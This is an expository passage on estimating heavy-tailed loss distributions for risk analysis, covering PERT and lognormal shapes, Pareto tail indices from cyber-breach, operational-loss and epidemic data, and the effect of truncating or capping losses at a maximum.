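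According to Vose Software's *Modeling expert opinion*, once an analyst has broken a model into enough parts, three-point estimates of each part are often quite sufficient. This is true of a budget with 200 similar items, where errors in the individual distributions' shapes mostly cancel out in the total, but not of a model in which one bad incident accounts for nearly all of an extreme year's losses.

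### Comparisons with recorded outcomes

The best test of PERT against records comes from its original field, project scheduling. Trietsch and Baker summarize the analysis in *PERT 21* (2011), and published it with two colleagues as *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* (2012). The researchers divided recorded activity times from several kinds of project by their estimates, where they had them, and tested whether the ratios were lognormal.

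In one residential construction project, the raw ratios failed the test. Many activities were recorded as finishing exactly on time, apparently because workers who finished early had reported the planned date. After the researchers corrected for this and for rounding, the remaining ratios passed easily. The lognormal was statistically plausible in all their tests, though sometimes only after such corrections, which weakens the result slightly.

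They also measured spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The values ranged from about 0.37 to above 2, with a median of about 1. By their calculation, PERT's beta gives a good approximation only up to 0.66, and 80% of the cases exceeded that. If the minimum is zero or more, the formulas for the two shapes limit the coefficient of variation to 0.85 for a standard PERT and 0.71 for a triangular, whatever three values the expert gives, so neither shape could reproduce the median project in the study.

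Trietsch and Baker also report that eight of nine related projects would have missed due dates that the PERT approach set for a 90% chance of success. This result is more dramatic, but it provides little evidence about the effect of shape, because they used lognormal times on both sides of the comparison and the main cause of the misses was optimistic estimates.

The mismatch should be worse for losses than for activity times, because losses vary more. A late task is usually late by weeks, not by a factor of 100. The lognormal from the expert's range has a coefficient of variation of 2.5, three times the maximum for a standard PERT. The expected mismatch is also consistent with the Cyentia Institute's finding that a lognormal fitted actual cyber losses much better than a version of PERT did.

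## Power-law tails and what loss data show

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit on losses, but its tail gets steeper as losses grow. In the example, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a factor of about 100 from $100 million to $1 billion, and by a factor of about 1,250 from $1 billion to $10 billion. A power-law tail never steepens, so that chance falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the loss.

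Researchers have reported power-law tails in cyber incidents, bank losses and large insurance claims. If the expert's incident has such a tail, the lognormal may understate the chance of a billion-dollar loss by a factor of ten or more, and the mean loss may be infinite.

### The tail index

The standard power-law model is the Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the distribution of wealth at the end of the 19th century. For any loss x above a starting amount u:

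- chance of exceeding x = chance of exceeding u × (u / x)^alpha

A smaller tail index, alpha, means a fatter tail. When the loss grows tenfold, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of 100 if alpha is 2, 32 if alpha is 1.5, 10 if alpha is 1 and 5 if alpha is 0.7.

Studies use different notation for power-law exponents. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) uses alpha for the exponent of the density curve, which is one higher than the tail index. An alpha of 1.74 in that paper is therefore a tail index of 0.74, which implies an infinite mean. Misreading 1.74 as the tail index would make the mean appear finite.

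A Pareto tail has a finite mean only if its tail index, alpha, is above 1. Suppose the expert gives losses above $100 million a 5% probability, and those losses follow a Pareto tail. If alpha is 1.5, losses between $100 million and $1 billion add $10.3 million to the mean loss per incident, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add $3.2 million, and the next tenfold band adds $1 million. The contributions keep shrinking and total $15 million. If alpha is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be exceeded, so every tenfold band adds the same $11.5 million and the mean is infinite. If alpha is below 1, each band adds more than the one before it.

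The variance gives large losses even more weight, because it averages squared distances from the mean. It is infinite when alpha is 2 or below. A tail with alpha 1.5 therefore has a finite mean but an infinite standard deviation.

Nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, and any cap on losses makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the cap. A simulation also produces a finite average, but when the true mean is infinite, that average tends to rise as the program simulates more years.

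### Five shapes from one expert

An analyst who wants a fatter tail can keep the lognormal for losses up to its 95th percentile, $100 million, and draw larger losses from a Pareto tail. Above $100 million, the chance that an incident costs more than x is then 5% × ($100 million / x)^alpha. At the 99.9th percentile, this chance is 0.1%, one-fiftieth of 5%, so the loss is $100 million × 50^(1/alpha), or $1.36 billion with alpha 1.5 and $5 billion with alpha 1.

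The table compares these two tails with the shapes from the earlier sections. All figures assume that an incident has happened.

| Shape | Reading of $1 million and $100 million | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | Limits | $37 million | $79 million | $91 million | $97 million | 0 |
| PERT | Limits | $23.5 million | $54 million | $68 million | $81 million | 0 |
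| Lognormal | 5th and 95th percentiles | $26.6 million | $100 million | $260 million | $756 million | 0.05% |
| Lognormal with Pareto tail, alpha 1.5 | 5th and 95th percentiles | $31 million | $100 million | $292 million | $1.36 billion | 0.16% |
| Lognormal with Pareto tail, alpha 1 | 5th and 95th percentiles | Infinite | $100 million | $500 million | $5 billion | 0.5% |

The triangular and PERT rows also use the expert's most likely loss of $10 million. The lognormal and the two Pareto versions are identical up to $100 million, so all three have a median of $10 million.

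An alpha of 1.5 is not an especially pessimistic choice. When both axes are logarithmic, a power-law tail is a straight line that falls with a steepness of alpha, while a lognormal tail gets steeper as losses grow. The lognormal's steepness is 1.47 at $100 million, so a Pareto tail with alpha 1.5 continues from there in almost the same direction. By $1 billion, the lognormal has steepened to 2.5.

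Both Pareto tails pass the board's test, which limits the yearly chance of losing more than $1 billion to 0.1%. That chance is 0.016% with alpha 1.5 and 0.05% with alpha 1. The board would approve the risk with alpha 1 even though its expected loss is infinite, because the test ignores the size of losses beyond $1 billion. It would reject the risk only if alpha were below about 0.70.

### Estimating the tail from records

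Analysts with enough loss records can estimate the tail instead of assuming it. The usual method is called peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a high threshold, sets aside every loss below it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large and very small observations, supplies the curve. For most common distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold roughly follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Given that a loss exceeds the threshold u:

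- chance of exceeding u + y = (1 + xi × y / beta)^(−1/xi)

Beta sets the scale and xi sets the shape. If xi is positive, the tail is a power law with a tail index of 1/xi, so the mean is infinite when xi is 1 or more. If xi is zero, the formula becomes an exponential. If xi is negative, losses have a maximum of u − beta/xi. The Pareto tail in the example, with alpha 1.5, has a xi of 0.67 and a beta of $67 million.

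The method prevents thousands of minor incidents from distorting the tail, which can happen when an analyst fits one lognormal to all the losses. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) combines the method with a regression technique that allows for differences between kinds of cyber event.

The estimated tail index is sensitive to the choice of threshold. If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses bias the estimate, and if it is too high, few losses remain. Analysts usually try many thresholds and look for a range where the estimate is stable. Even then, the estimate is imprecise. For a pure Pareto tail, its standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. A firm with 1,000 recorded incidents has 50 above the 95th percentile. If the true index is 1, the firm's estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3, so it can't show whether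 the mean is finite, which requires an index above 1.

### Why a lognormal can pass for a power law

This calculation assumes that the tail is a power law. Many researchers have made that assumption because their data looked straight on a log-log plot. Clauset and colleagues showed that this is weak evidence. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight.

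They proposed a stricter test. The researcher fits a power law above a threshold and measures the largest gap between the fitted and recorded cumulative shares, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. A computer then generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures the gap again. The p-value is the fraction of artificial datasets whose gap is larger than the real one. If it is 0.1 or less, the researcher rejects the power law because chance would not readily explain a gap as large as the real one. A high p-value therefore means the data are consistent with a power law, whereas in most research a low p-value supports the researcher's hypothesis.

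A high p-value is weak support for a power law when data are scarce. In the simulations in "Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data", samples of up to 100 values from lognormal and exponential distributions typically passed the test for a power law too. The test statistic is also relatively insensitive to differences at the far end of the tail. The paper therefore recommends comparing the power law directly with its rivals. Of 24 datasets that others had thought might follow power laws, from earthquakes to book sales, 17 were consistent with one, but the paper could rule out a lognormal for only one of the 24.

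The example shows why so much data is necessary. Among 1,000 incidents, the lognormal predicts an average of 0.5 losses above $1 billion and the Pareto tail with alpha 1.5 predicts 1.6, so a record with one such loss would fit either.

A larger sigma makes the two shapes even harder to tell apart. The lognormal that the Cyentia Institute fitted to public cyber losses has a sigma of 3.07. On a log-log plot, its steepness is 0.67 at the 95th percentile, about $44 million, and reaches only 0.97 at $1 billion. Over most of the range where large losses occur, it looks much like a power law with an infinite mean, although its mean is about $32 million. A researcher who studies only the large losses could reasonably report a tail index below 1 for data that someone else has fitted with a lognormal.

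### Counting stolen records and victims

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and losses of personal data between 2000 and November 2008. They measured each by the number of identities it exposed, which let them compare very different incidents and organisations. Above about 70,000 identities, they estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. They also fitted a more flexible curve, the stretched exponential, and found that its extra parameter added nothing above that threshold.

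With an index of 0.7, the largest breach on record typically accounts for about 30% of all the identities ever exposed. The average breach size also keeps growing as the record gets longer, even if breaches become no more frequent or serious, because a longer record is more likely to include an enormous one.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015 and reached a different answer. They fitted more than 20 distributions to breaches of every size, and only the lognormal fitted acceptably, with a p-value of 0.21. All the others, including the power law, had p-values below 0.05. Fitting every size is a demanding test for a power law, which Maillart and Sornette had proposed only for large breaches. However, the largest breaches deviate from the fitted lognormal.

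Edwards and colleagues concluded that the earlier power law was indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal, and their parameters support this. For malicious breaches, the fitted lognormal has a sigma of about 3.3, and its steepness on the log-log plot is 0.45 at 70,000 records, 0.66 at one million and 0.85 at ten million. A straight line with a steepness of 0.7 stays close to the curve over this range.

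Maillart and Sornette noticed that their data bend away from the power law below 70,000 identities, and argued that this is because small breaches are missing from the records. Criminals had infected millions of home computers, and each infection could be a small theft that no database listed. If Maillart and Sornette are right, the left side of the lognormal partly reflects which breaches get reported. Fitting the whole curve then lets reporting habits influence the estimated tail, much as small accidental disclosures did in the Cyentia Institute's 2025 data.

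Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, merged two databases covering all countries and kept the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. The estimated tail index fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, so the tail was getting fatter. But they also found that breach sizes had a maximum, about 200 million records at the time. Under their model, 10% of these breaches exceed ten million records, compared with about 2.5% under a plain Pareto tail that has an index of 0.7 and also starts at 50,000 records.

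The evidence for the maximum comes from applying peaks over threshold to the logarithms of the breach sizes, which gave a clearly negative xi. A slightly negative xi would be weak evidence, because logarithms of lognormal data also produce one at any practical threshold, even though a lognormal has no maximum. But the estimates, between about −0.6 and −0.8 at the chosen threshold, are well below what lognormal data would usually produce. In a simpler version of the model, the average large breach is 3.1 million records with the maximum and infinite without it.

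Insurers worry most about single events that hit many firms at once, such as a faulty update to widely used software. In the most recent work, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events, linked to over 5,000 claims. They ranked the events by the number of firms that claimed rather than by the size of the loss, because insured losses stop at the policy limit and open claims often contain placeholder amounts. They also adjusted the ranking for the number of claims in each year.

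The power law passed the test with a p-value of 0.524 and a tail index of 0.74. In resampled versions of the data, the lognormal fitted slightly better on average, but the difference was far from significant. Henderson and colleagues chose the power law because they were looking for a worst case. They extrapolated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest of the period, which they put at $200 billion, should occur about once in 206 years. The standard deviation of that estimate across resamples was 621 years.

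They find this reassuring because natural disasters have caused losses that large more often. But the power law extends beyond $200 billion, so that figure cannot serve as an upper bound. Under their fit, an event ten times larger is only 5.5 times rarer. If costs rise in proportion to victims, each tenfold band adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the band below it, and the mean is infinite.

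### Losses in money

A loss exceedance curve measures losses in dollars, so record counts have to be converted to costs, and the conversion changes the tail index if costs don't rise in proportion to records. Edwards and colleagues compare two cost models. In the first, each record costs a flat $201, which leaves the index at 0.7. In the second, by Jacobs, the cost is proportional to the number of records raised to the power 0.7584, so doubling the records increases the cost by about 69%. Under that model, the index for dollars is the index for records divided by 0.7584.

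Maillart and Sornette's 0.7 then becomes 0.92, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.05, so the mean could be finite. The cost model also greatly changes Edwards and colleagues' projection of what breaches would cost over three years, which was $8.9 billion to $179 billion with the flat rate and $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion with Jacobs's model. They note that the data behind both are not public.

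Tail indices estimated directly from money losses are also often near or below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects several such estimates. In 2004, Moscadelli reported indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight business lines, using data the Basel Committee had gathered from banks on operational losses, such as fraud and system failures. Six of the eight were below 1, though only two significantly so. For cyber losses, Eling and Wirfs in 2019 and Eling and Schnell in 2020 found indices between 0.6 and 0.7. Estimates for older kinds of insurance are also near 1, at about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses and roughly 1 for a set of Belgian fire losses.

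The best-known evidence that cyber losses have a finite mean comes from France. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) analysed cyber complaints made from July 2015 to April 2019 to the Gendarmerie, which polices rural and suburban areas. Of 208,037 complaints, 60,985 gave a positive loss. Their algorithm joins a lognormal body to a generalized Pareto tail and chooses the threshold automatically, here just under €10,000. The estimated tail index was 1.24 (95% range 1.21 to 1.26). They concluded that the mean is most probably finite, which they call a necessary condition for insuring the risk.

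The narrow range does not reflect how much the estimate depends on the fitting method. When Dacorogna and colleagues fitted the same tail by maximum likelihood, the standard technique, they got an xi of 0.983, with a range of 0.930 to 1.036. That xi corresponds to a tail index of about 1.02, and the range includes values of 1 or more, for which the mean is infinite. They prefer their own estimate because it follows the most extreme losses more closely, whereas the other methods fit the start of the tail well but make it too fat further out. This is a sensible reason, but the finite mean still depends on choosing one of two defensible fits.

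The French losses are also much smaller than the expert's. Most complaints came from individuals, the median loss was €522, and the largest was about €8 million. To use the index for a company's billion-dollar losses, an analyst would have to assume that the same power law continues for another two orders of magnitude.

### A p-value read the wrong way round

Decentralized finance, meaning financial services that run as programs on blockchains, has an unusually public record of losses. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) compiled 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and examined the losses in the 601 where an emergency measure, such as freezing an account, could have helped. They report an alpha of about 1.33 and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.150 (p < 0.001), which they take as confirmation of a power law.

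This result is usually read the opposite way, as evidence against the power law. The test checks whether the losses could plausibly have come from the fitted power law, and a p-value below 0.001 indicates that they almost certainly did not. A statistic of 0.150 means that at some loss size, the fitted and actual cumulative shares differ by 15 percentage points. Elem and Talmon appear to have treated a small p-value as a sign of success, as it would be in a test for a difference between two groups.

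The losses may still have a fat tail. A power law could fit the largest losses even if it doesn't fit all 601, but Elem and Talmon report neither a threshold nor a comparison with a lognormal. They also don't specify whether 1.33 is the tail index or the density exponent. If it is the density exponent, the tail index would be only 0.33.

The observation that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses is better supported. It shows that losses are highly concentrated, but not that they follow a power law. A lognormal distribution with a sigma of about 2.2 would concentrate them just as much. If a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.33 described all 601 losses, the costliest 50 would account for only about 54% of the total.

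### What the estimates imply for the example

An analyst could take any of these indices and attach the corresponding tail to the expert's range at $100 million:

| Source of the index | What it measures | Tail index | Chance of more than $1 billion, given an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eling and Wirfs; Eling and Schnell | Cyber losses in money | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Maillart and Sornette | Stolen identities | 0.7 | 1.0% |
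| The same, with Jacobs's cost model | Estimated cost | 0.92 | 0.6% |
| Henderson and colleagues | Firms affected | 0.74 | 0.9% |
| Moscadelli | Banks' operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.3% to 1.0% |
| Dacorogna and colleagues, maximum likelihood | Losses in complaints | 1.02 | 0.5% |
| Dacorogna and colleagues, own algorithm | Losses in complaints | 1.24 | 0.3% |

Every figure in the table is at least five times the lognormal's 0.05%. The board's 1% limit falls at the upper end of the table's range, so the board would approve the risk under most of these indices and reject it under the lowest.

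The largest losses influence the index most, but their records are the least reliable. When Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest complaints by hand, the most common error was a missing decimal point, which had turned losses such as €500.00 into €50,000. In commercial databases, the largest entries may be headline sums that never become actual losses. Some analysts therefore trim the data, dropping a few of the largest losses before estimating the index. This reduces the effect of bad figures but may discard the best evidence about the tail. For the losses in Advisen, a commercial database of cyber events, the choice of estimator and the amount of trimming can determine whether an insurance premium is affordable or prohibitive.

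A study's definition of a loss can exclude extreme losses, as trimming does. Elem and Talmon left out ten collapses, including those of the Terra currency and the FTX exchange, because no emergency measure could have prevented them. That suits a study of emergency measures, but the ten collapses cost $61.8 billion, more than six times as much as the 601 remaining incidents combined.

Borrowing an index for a single firm is also problematic because nearly all these estimates pool organisations of very different sizes, and Maillart and Sornette's explanation of the power law depends on this pooling. In their data, the largest breaches grow somewhat faster than in proportion to an organisation's number of employees. Organisation sizes follow a power law with an index near 1, so a few giants can suffer breaches that would be impossible elsewhere. They found that these differences in size explained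 almost all of the power law in breaches. Within one organisation, an intruder seemed about as likely to take many records as few, up to a ceiling that depended on the organisation's size.

On that account, the fat tail mostly reflects differences between organisations, and the expert already knows which firm the estimate is about. The Cyentia Institute's figures are evidence against this, because losses vary by several orders of magnitude even among firms with similar revenue. A firm's size limits how many records it can lose much more than it limits the cost of lawsuits or of damage to other people's systems.

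## Setting a maximum possible loss

Setting a maximum loss gives even an infinite-mean tail a finite mean, but how much the choice of maximum matters depends on the tail. Cutting off the example's lognormal at $1 billion lowers its mean by about 3%. For the Pareto tail with an alpha of 1, the mean grows without limit as the analyst raises the maximum.

The result also depends on what the simulation does with a draw above the maximum. It can discard the draw, count it as the maximum, or split the loss between the party who pays up to a limit and whoever bears the rest.

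### Truncating, capping and limiting

Truncating treats losses above the maximum, H, as impossible. The program discards any draw above H and draws again, which scales up the probability of everything below. If S(x) is the original chance that an incident costs more than x, then for any x below H:

- truncated chance of exceeding x = (S(x) − S(H)) / (1 − S(H))

*Use of Hazard Functions for Determining Power-Law Behaviour in Data* (Bailey, 2025) describes the same operation for the density curve, in which the analyst divides the curve by the probability that a value falls below the cut.

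Truncation lowers the whole curve. If the analyst truncates the alpha 1 tail at $1 billion, the chance that an incident costs more than $500 million falls from 1% to 0.5%. The chance that it costs more than $100 million falls from 5% to 4.5%, so the curve no longer matches the expert's range. Rescaling only the part above $100 million keeps that chance at 5%.

Capping keeps every incident but counts any loss above H as exactly H:

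- capped loss = the smaller of X and H, where X is the original loss

The curve stays the same up to H, then drops straight to zero. With the alpha 1 tail and a $1 billion cap, one incident in 200 costs exactly $1 billion.

A limit on what one party pays uses the same arithmetic but leaves the loss itself alone. If an insurer or a firm pays at most K:

- payment = the smaller of X and K
- loss left for others = X − K if X is above K, otherwise zero

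The payer's curve looks just like a capped one. The curve for the total loss has not changed.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Taleb and Cirillo's *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) uses "hard truncation" for discarding larger losses and rescaling the distribution. Their *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (2016) uses it for counting larger losses as the maximum. In Perline's *Strong, Weak and False Inverse Power Laws* (2005), a truncated dataset is usually one that lacks its small values. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) lists policy limits among the reasons for truncating a distribution, but an insurer still pays the limit when a claim exceeds it, so capping describes its losses better.

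Truncating or capping losses at $1 billion would answer the board's question by assumption, because both set the chance of a larger loss to zero.

### How much the mean depends on the maximum

The table shows the mean loss per incident for four tails that all match the expert's range before the analyst applies a maximum. The last tail uses the index of 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette estimated for stolen identities.

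| Tail above $100 million | Operation | Maximum of $1 billion | Maximum of $1 trillion | Maximum of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | Truncated | $25.9 million | $26.6 million | $26.6 million |
| Lognormal | Capped | $26.4 million | $26.6 million | $26.6 million |
| Pareto, alpha 1.5 | Truncated | $26.2 million | $30.7 million | $30.9 million |
| Pareto, alpha 1.5 | Capped | $27.7 million | $30.8 million | $30.9 million |
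| Pareto, alpha 1 | Truncated | $27.5 million | $62 million | $85 million |
| Pareto, alpha 1 | Capped | $32.4 million | $67 million | $90 million |
| Pareto, alpha 0.7 | Truncated | $27.8 million | $189 million | $740 million |
| Pareto, alpha 0.7 | Capped | $37.5 million | $268 million | $1.06 billion |

For the lognormal and the alpha 1.5 tail, a maximum of $1 trillion or more makes almost no difference to the mean, so an analyst using either tail can choose a round number in that range without refining it.

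For the alpha 1 tail, losses up to $100 million contribute $15.9 million to the mean. If the maximum loss is H million dollars, the capped mean in millions is 15.9 + 5 + 5 × ln(H/100). Multiplying H by ten adds 5 × ln 10, or about $11.5 million. When alpha is below 1, the tail's contribution grows roughly in proportion to H^(1 − alpha). With an alpha of 0.7, each tenfold increase in a large H about doubles that contribution.

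Truncating at $1 billion makes the four tails look more alike than they are, with mean losses between $25.9 million and $27.8 million, because truncation discards more probability from fatter tails. Capping keeps that probability at $1 billion, and the mean losses then range from $26.4 million to $37.5 million.

A maximum affects percentiles much less than it affects the mean, provided the maximum is well above those percentiles. With the alpha 1 tail, the 99.9th percentile is $5 billion whether the maximum is $1 trillion or $100 trillion, and the two loss exceedance curves would look nearly identical on a slide. But the expected loss is about a third higher with the larger maximum. The exact value of a remote maximum therefore matters to a firm that uses the mean to set a budget or a premium, but matters little to one that uses the curve only to check a $1 billion threshold.

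*Infinite-mean models in risk management* warns that bounding an infinite-mean model may give varying or even misleading results. It argues for using infinite-mean models anyway because they often fit the data better.

### Recovering a mean from a bounded tail

Cirillo and Taleb developed a method for losses that appear to have an infinite mean but must have a large, finite bound. Extreme value theory treats bounded and unbounded tails differently, and data that stop far short of the bound look unbounded. They stretch the losses so that the bound moves to infinity, fit an ordinary power-law tail, and then reverse the stretching.

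For a loss Y between a lower limit L and a maximum H, the stretched loss is:

- Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Suppose H is $1 trillion and L is small enough to ignore. A loss of $1 billion becomes $1.0005 billion, so the stretching barely changes the losses an analyst is likely to have on record. A loss of $500 billion becomes $693 billion, one of $990 billion becomes $4.6 trillion, and a loss equal to the maximum becomes infinite.

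The analyst applies this formula to every recorded loss and fits a generalized Pareto tail to the results, as in peaks over threshold. That gives a tail index alpha and a scale beta. If L is now the threshold of the fit, reversing the stretch gives a finite mean for losses above it:

- mean above L = L + (H − L) × e^c × c^alpha × Γ(1 − alpha, c), where c = alpha × beta / H

Γ here is the upper incomplete gamma function, which statistical software can calculate. Cirillo and Taleb call the result a "shadow mean" because it is not visible in the data. For the example's alpha 1 tail with a $1 trillion maximum, the method gives an overall mean of $64 million, between the $62 million from truncating and the $67 million from capping.

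The method's advantage over a plain average is clearest in a test where Cirillo and Taleb knew the true mean. They drew 1,000 values from a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8, truncated at 100 million. The true mean was 5,940, the sample average was 3,516 and their method gave 5,922. The match was this close partly by luck, because they had estimated the index as 0.82. With the exact index, the formula gives about 6,900, which is 16% too high but still much closer than the sample average.

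### Seventy-two epidemics

Their best-known application is to epidemic deaths. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people, and took the world's population of 7.7 billion as the maximum possible death toll. They fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. The estimated xi was 1.62 (standard error 0.52), which corresponds to a tail index of 0.62, so the mean would be infinite if there were no bound.

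Those 25 epidemics killed 13.9 million people on average, and the Black Death accounts for about 40% of their total deaths. Their shadow mean was 20.1 million. Combining it with the smaller epidemics raised the average for all 72 from 4.9 million to 7 million. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the plain average understates the risk.

Their fit seems to imply an even higher figure, about 57 million. The 20.1 million appears to come from a scale parameter adjusted to describe all 72 epidemics, although they compare it with the average of the 25 large ones. The higher figure comes from using the same formula with the scale they fitted to those 25.

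The physicist Álvaro Corral disputed both the power law and the stretching. His 2020 paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, found that a lognormal tail fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. The fitted power-law index was also unstable, rising as he raised the threshold and exceeding 1 at the highest thresholds. *The Probability Conflation*, a 2023 reply to other critics of Taleb's work, nevertheless repeats that the index for pandemics is well below 1.

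Corral also found that the stretching raises the death toll of the Black Death, the largest epidemic on record, from 137.5 million to 138.7 million, and changes the tolls of all the others less. The records therefore contain almost no information about how the tail behaves near its bound, and the mean depends on the formula the analyst picks.

In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) compared ways of imposing a maximum, holding the tail index at 0.62 and the maximum at 8 billion deaths. The mean for epidemics above 200,000 deaths was 18.3 million with truncation, 26.5 million with Cirillo and Taleb's stretching and 29.9 million with capping. Similar stretching formulas gave means from 3.9 million to 20.7 million. The models with a hard maximum barely differ below a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of including one that large.

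In Corral's comparison, truncation gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's method, which contradicts their claim that truncation would give a higher one, particularly when alpha is below 1. They describe their method as a smooth alternative to truncation, but mapping an unbounded tail onto a finite range moves all the probability above the maximum to just below it, much as capping does. With Corral's settings, capping implies that one in 700 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kills everyone on Earth, and these epidemics add about 11.5 million deaths to the mean. Corral sees no reason to give such events so much probability.

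Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless when the data can't constrain it, and that risk assessments should use other measures. That is persuasive for epidemics, where no record can show which way of ending the tail is right. In a loss model the choice is sometimes easier. If a firm can't lose more than its value, incidents that would otherwise cause larger losses still happen, so it is correct to cap the losses rather than truncate the distribution.

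Cirillo and Taleb address concerns about the choice of maximum by varying it. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they applied the method to 565 armed conflicts. Raising the maximum from 7.2 billion deaths to 9 billion increased the mean for large conflicts from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. For banks' operational losses, they halved a $100 billion maximum. The 99th percentile of one business line's losses hardly changed, while the average of the losses beyond it fell by 13%. They say that changes within an order of magnitude do not alter their conclusions. This is reasonable when the maximum is the world's population, which demographers know to within a few percent, but the plausible maximum for a financial loss can be uncertain by a factor of 1,000 or more.

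### Where a maximum comes from

An insurance policy's limit is the easiest maximum to defend because it is written in a contract, but it applies only to that contract. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, and each one adds to the reinsurer's maximum possible loss. Similarly, a building's insured value limits the cost of replacing the building but not the claims from neighbours if a fire spreads.

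Analysts who set the maximum at the largest loss in their records will almost always set it too low, and never too high. *Modelling Censored Losses Using Splicing* (2016) cites a proof that the largest observed loss is nonetheless the maximum likelihood estimate of a Pareto distribution's upper end when that end is unknown. If incidents are independent and the risk is not changing, the 20th incident has a 5% chance of setting a new record, whatever the distribution. With an alpha 1 tail, half of all new records are at least twice the old one.

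A more sophisticated estimate can fail too. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues put the maximum size of a data breach at about 200 million records. Yahoo later disclosed that a 2013 theft had affected all three billion of its accounts, so a breach 15 times the estimated maximum had already happened before the estimate came out.

Physical limits seem firmer. Taleb and Cirillo's list includes the energy available to an earthquake and the size of the planet. But we may not know the value of a limit even when it certainly exists. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) tries to estimate one for Groningen, the site of a large Dutch gas field, by fitting distributions whose tails end at an unknown point. Such methods need the largest observations to depart visibly from a power law, which happens only if some of them are close to the limit.

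A limit can also be correct but much too high. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, but Corral calls world population a rather bad upper bound because an outbreak need not spread through everyone. When Corral made the tail fade out gradually, starting around a tenth of the world's population, the mean death toll fell to 6.6 million. The financial equivalent of using world population would be to cap a firm's loss at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. That cap is safe, but with an alpha of 0.7 it gives a mean of over $1 billion per incident, almost all of it from losses that nobody has shown to be possible.

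For a firm's own losses, the natural maximum is its equity, the firm's value to its shareholders. Cirillo and Taleb give the example of a bank worth $10 billion. A $15 billion loss is no worse for the bank than a $10 billion loss, since either ruins it. This limit can change because a firm's value may fall for other reasons just before the loss occurs, but equity is usually known to within a factor of about two.

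Creditors, customers, injured third parties or taxpayers bear the remaining $5 billion, because limited liability means shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this, and say they are discussing only losses to the bank, not losses that spread through the wider system.

Suppose the firm in the example is worth $1 billion and the total harm from an incident can't exceed $1 trillion. With the lognormal, the firm bears 99% of the expected harm, so its own loss curve is a good guide to the total harm. With the alpha 1 tail, the expected harm is $67 million per incident, of which the firm bears $32.4 million and others bear $34.5 million. With an alpha of 0.7, others bear 86% of the expected harm.

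Capping the maximum loss at a developer's equity is right for a board that wants to know what its shareholders could lose, but that cap is too low for a regulator. A developer worth $100 million could still cause more than $1 billion in property damage, the threshold in California's SB 53.

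## Uncertainty about the parameters

In every version of the example so far, the analyst has treated the parameters as known. If sigma is known to be 1.4, only chance determines whether an incident costs $3 million or $300 million. In practice nobody knows sigma exactly. Data from a thousand past incidents would allow a good estimate of it, but wouldn't reveal what the next incident will cost. Statisticians call the chance variation aleatory uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. In *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* (2000), Cairns adds uncertainty about which model is right and observes that actuaries commonly treat only chance variation rigorously.

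Using a single best estimate of sigma makes the tail too thin, even if the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. This is because raising sigma adds far more to the chance of a huge loss than lowering it by the same amount takes away. Suppose sigma could equally well be 1.2 or 1.6, with a median loss of $10 million either way. The chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion is 0.006% if sigma is 1.2 and 0.2% if it is 1.6. The average is 0.1%, twice the chance given by a single best estimate of 1.4.

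### How often 90% ranges contain the truth

People's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* They asked IT professionals and university students for ranges about both the IT industry and the students' university. People who knew the subject gave ranges that were closer to the truth but also narrower. The two effects cancelled out, so the experts' ranges contained the true value no more often than the non-experts' did.

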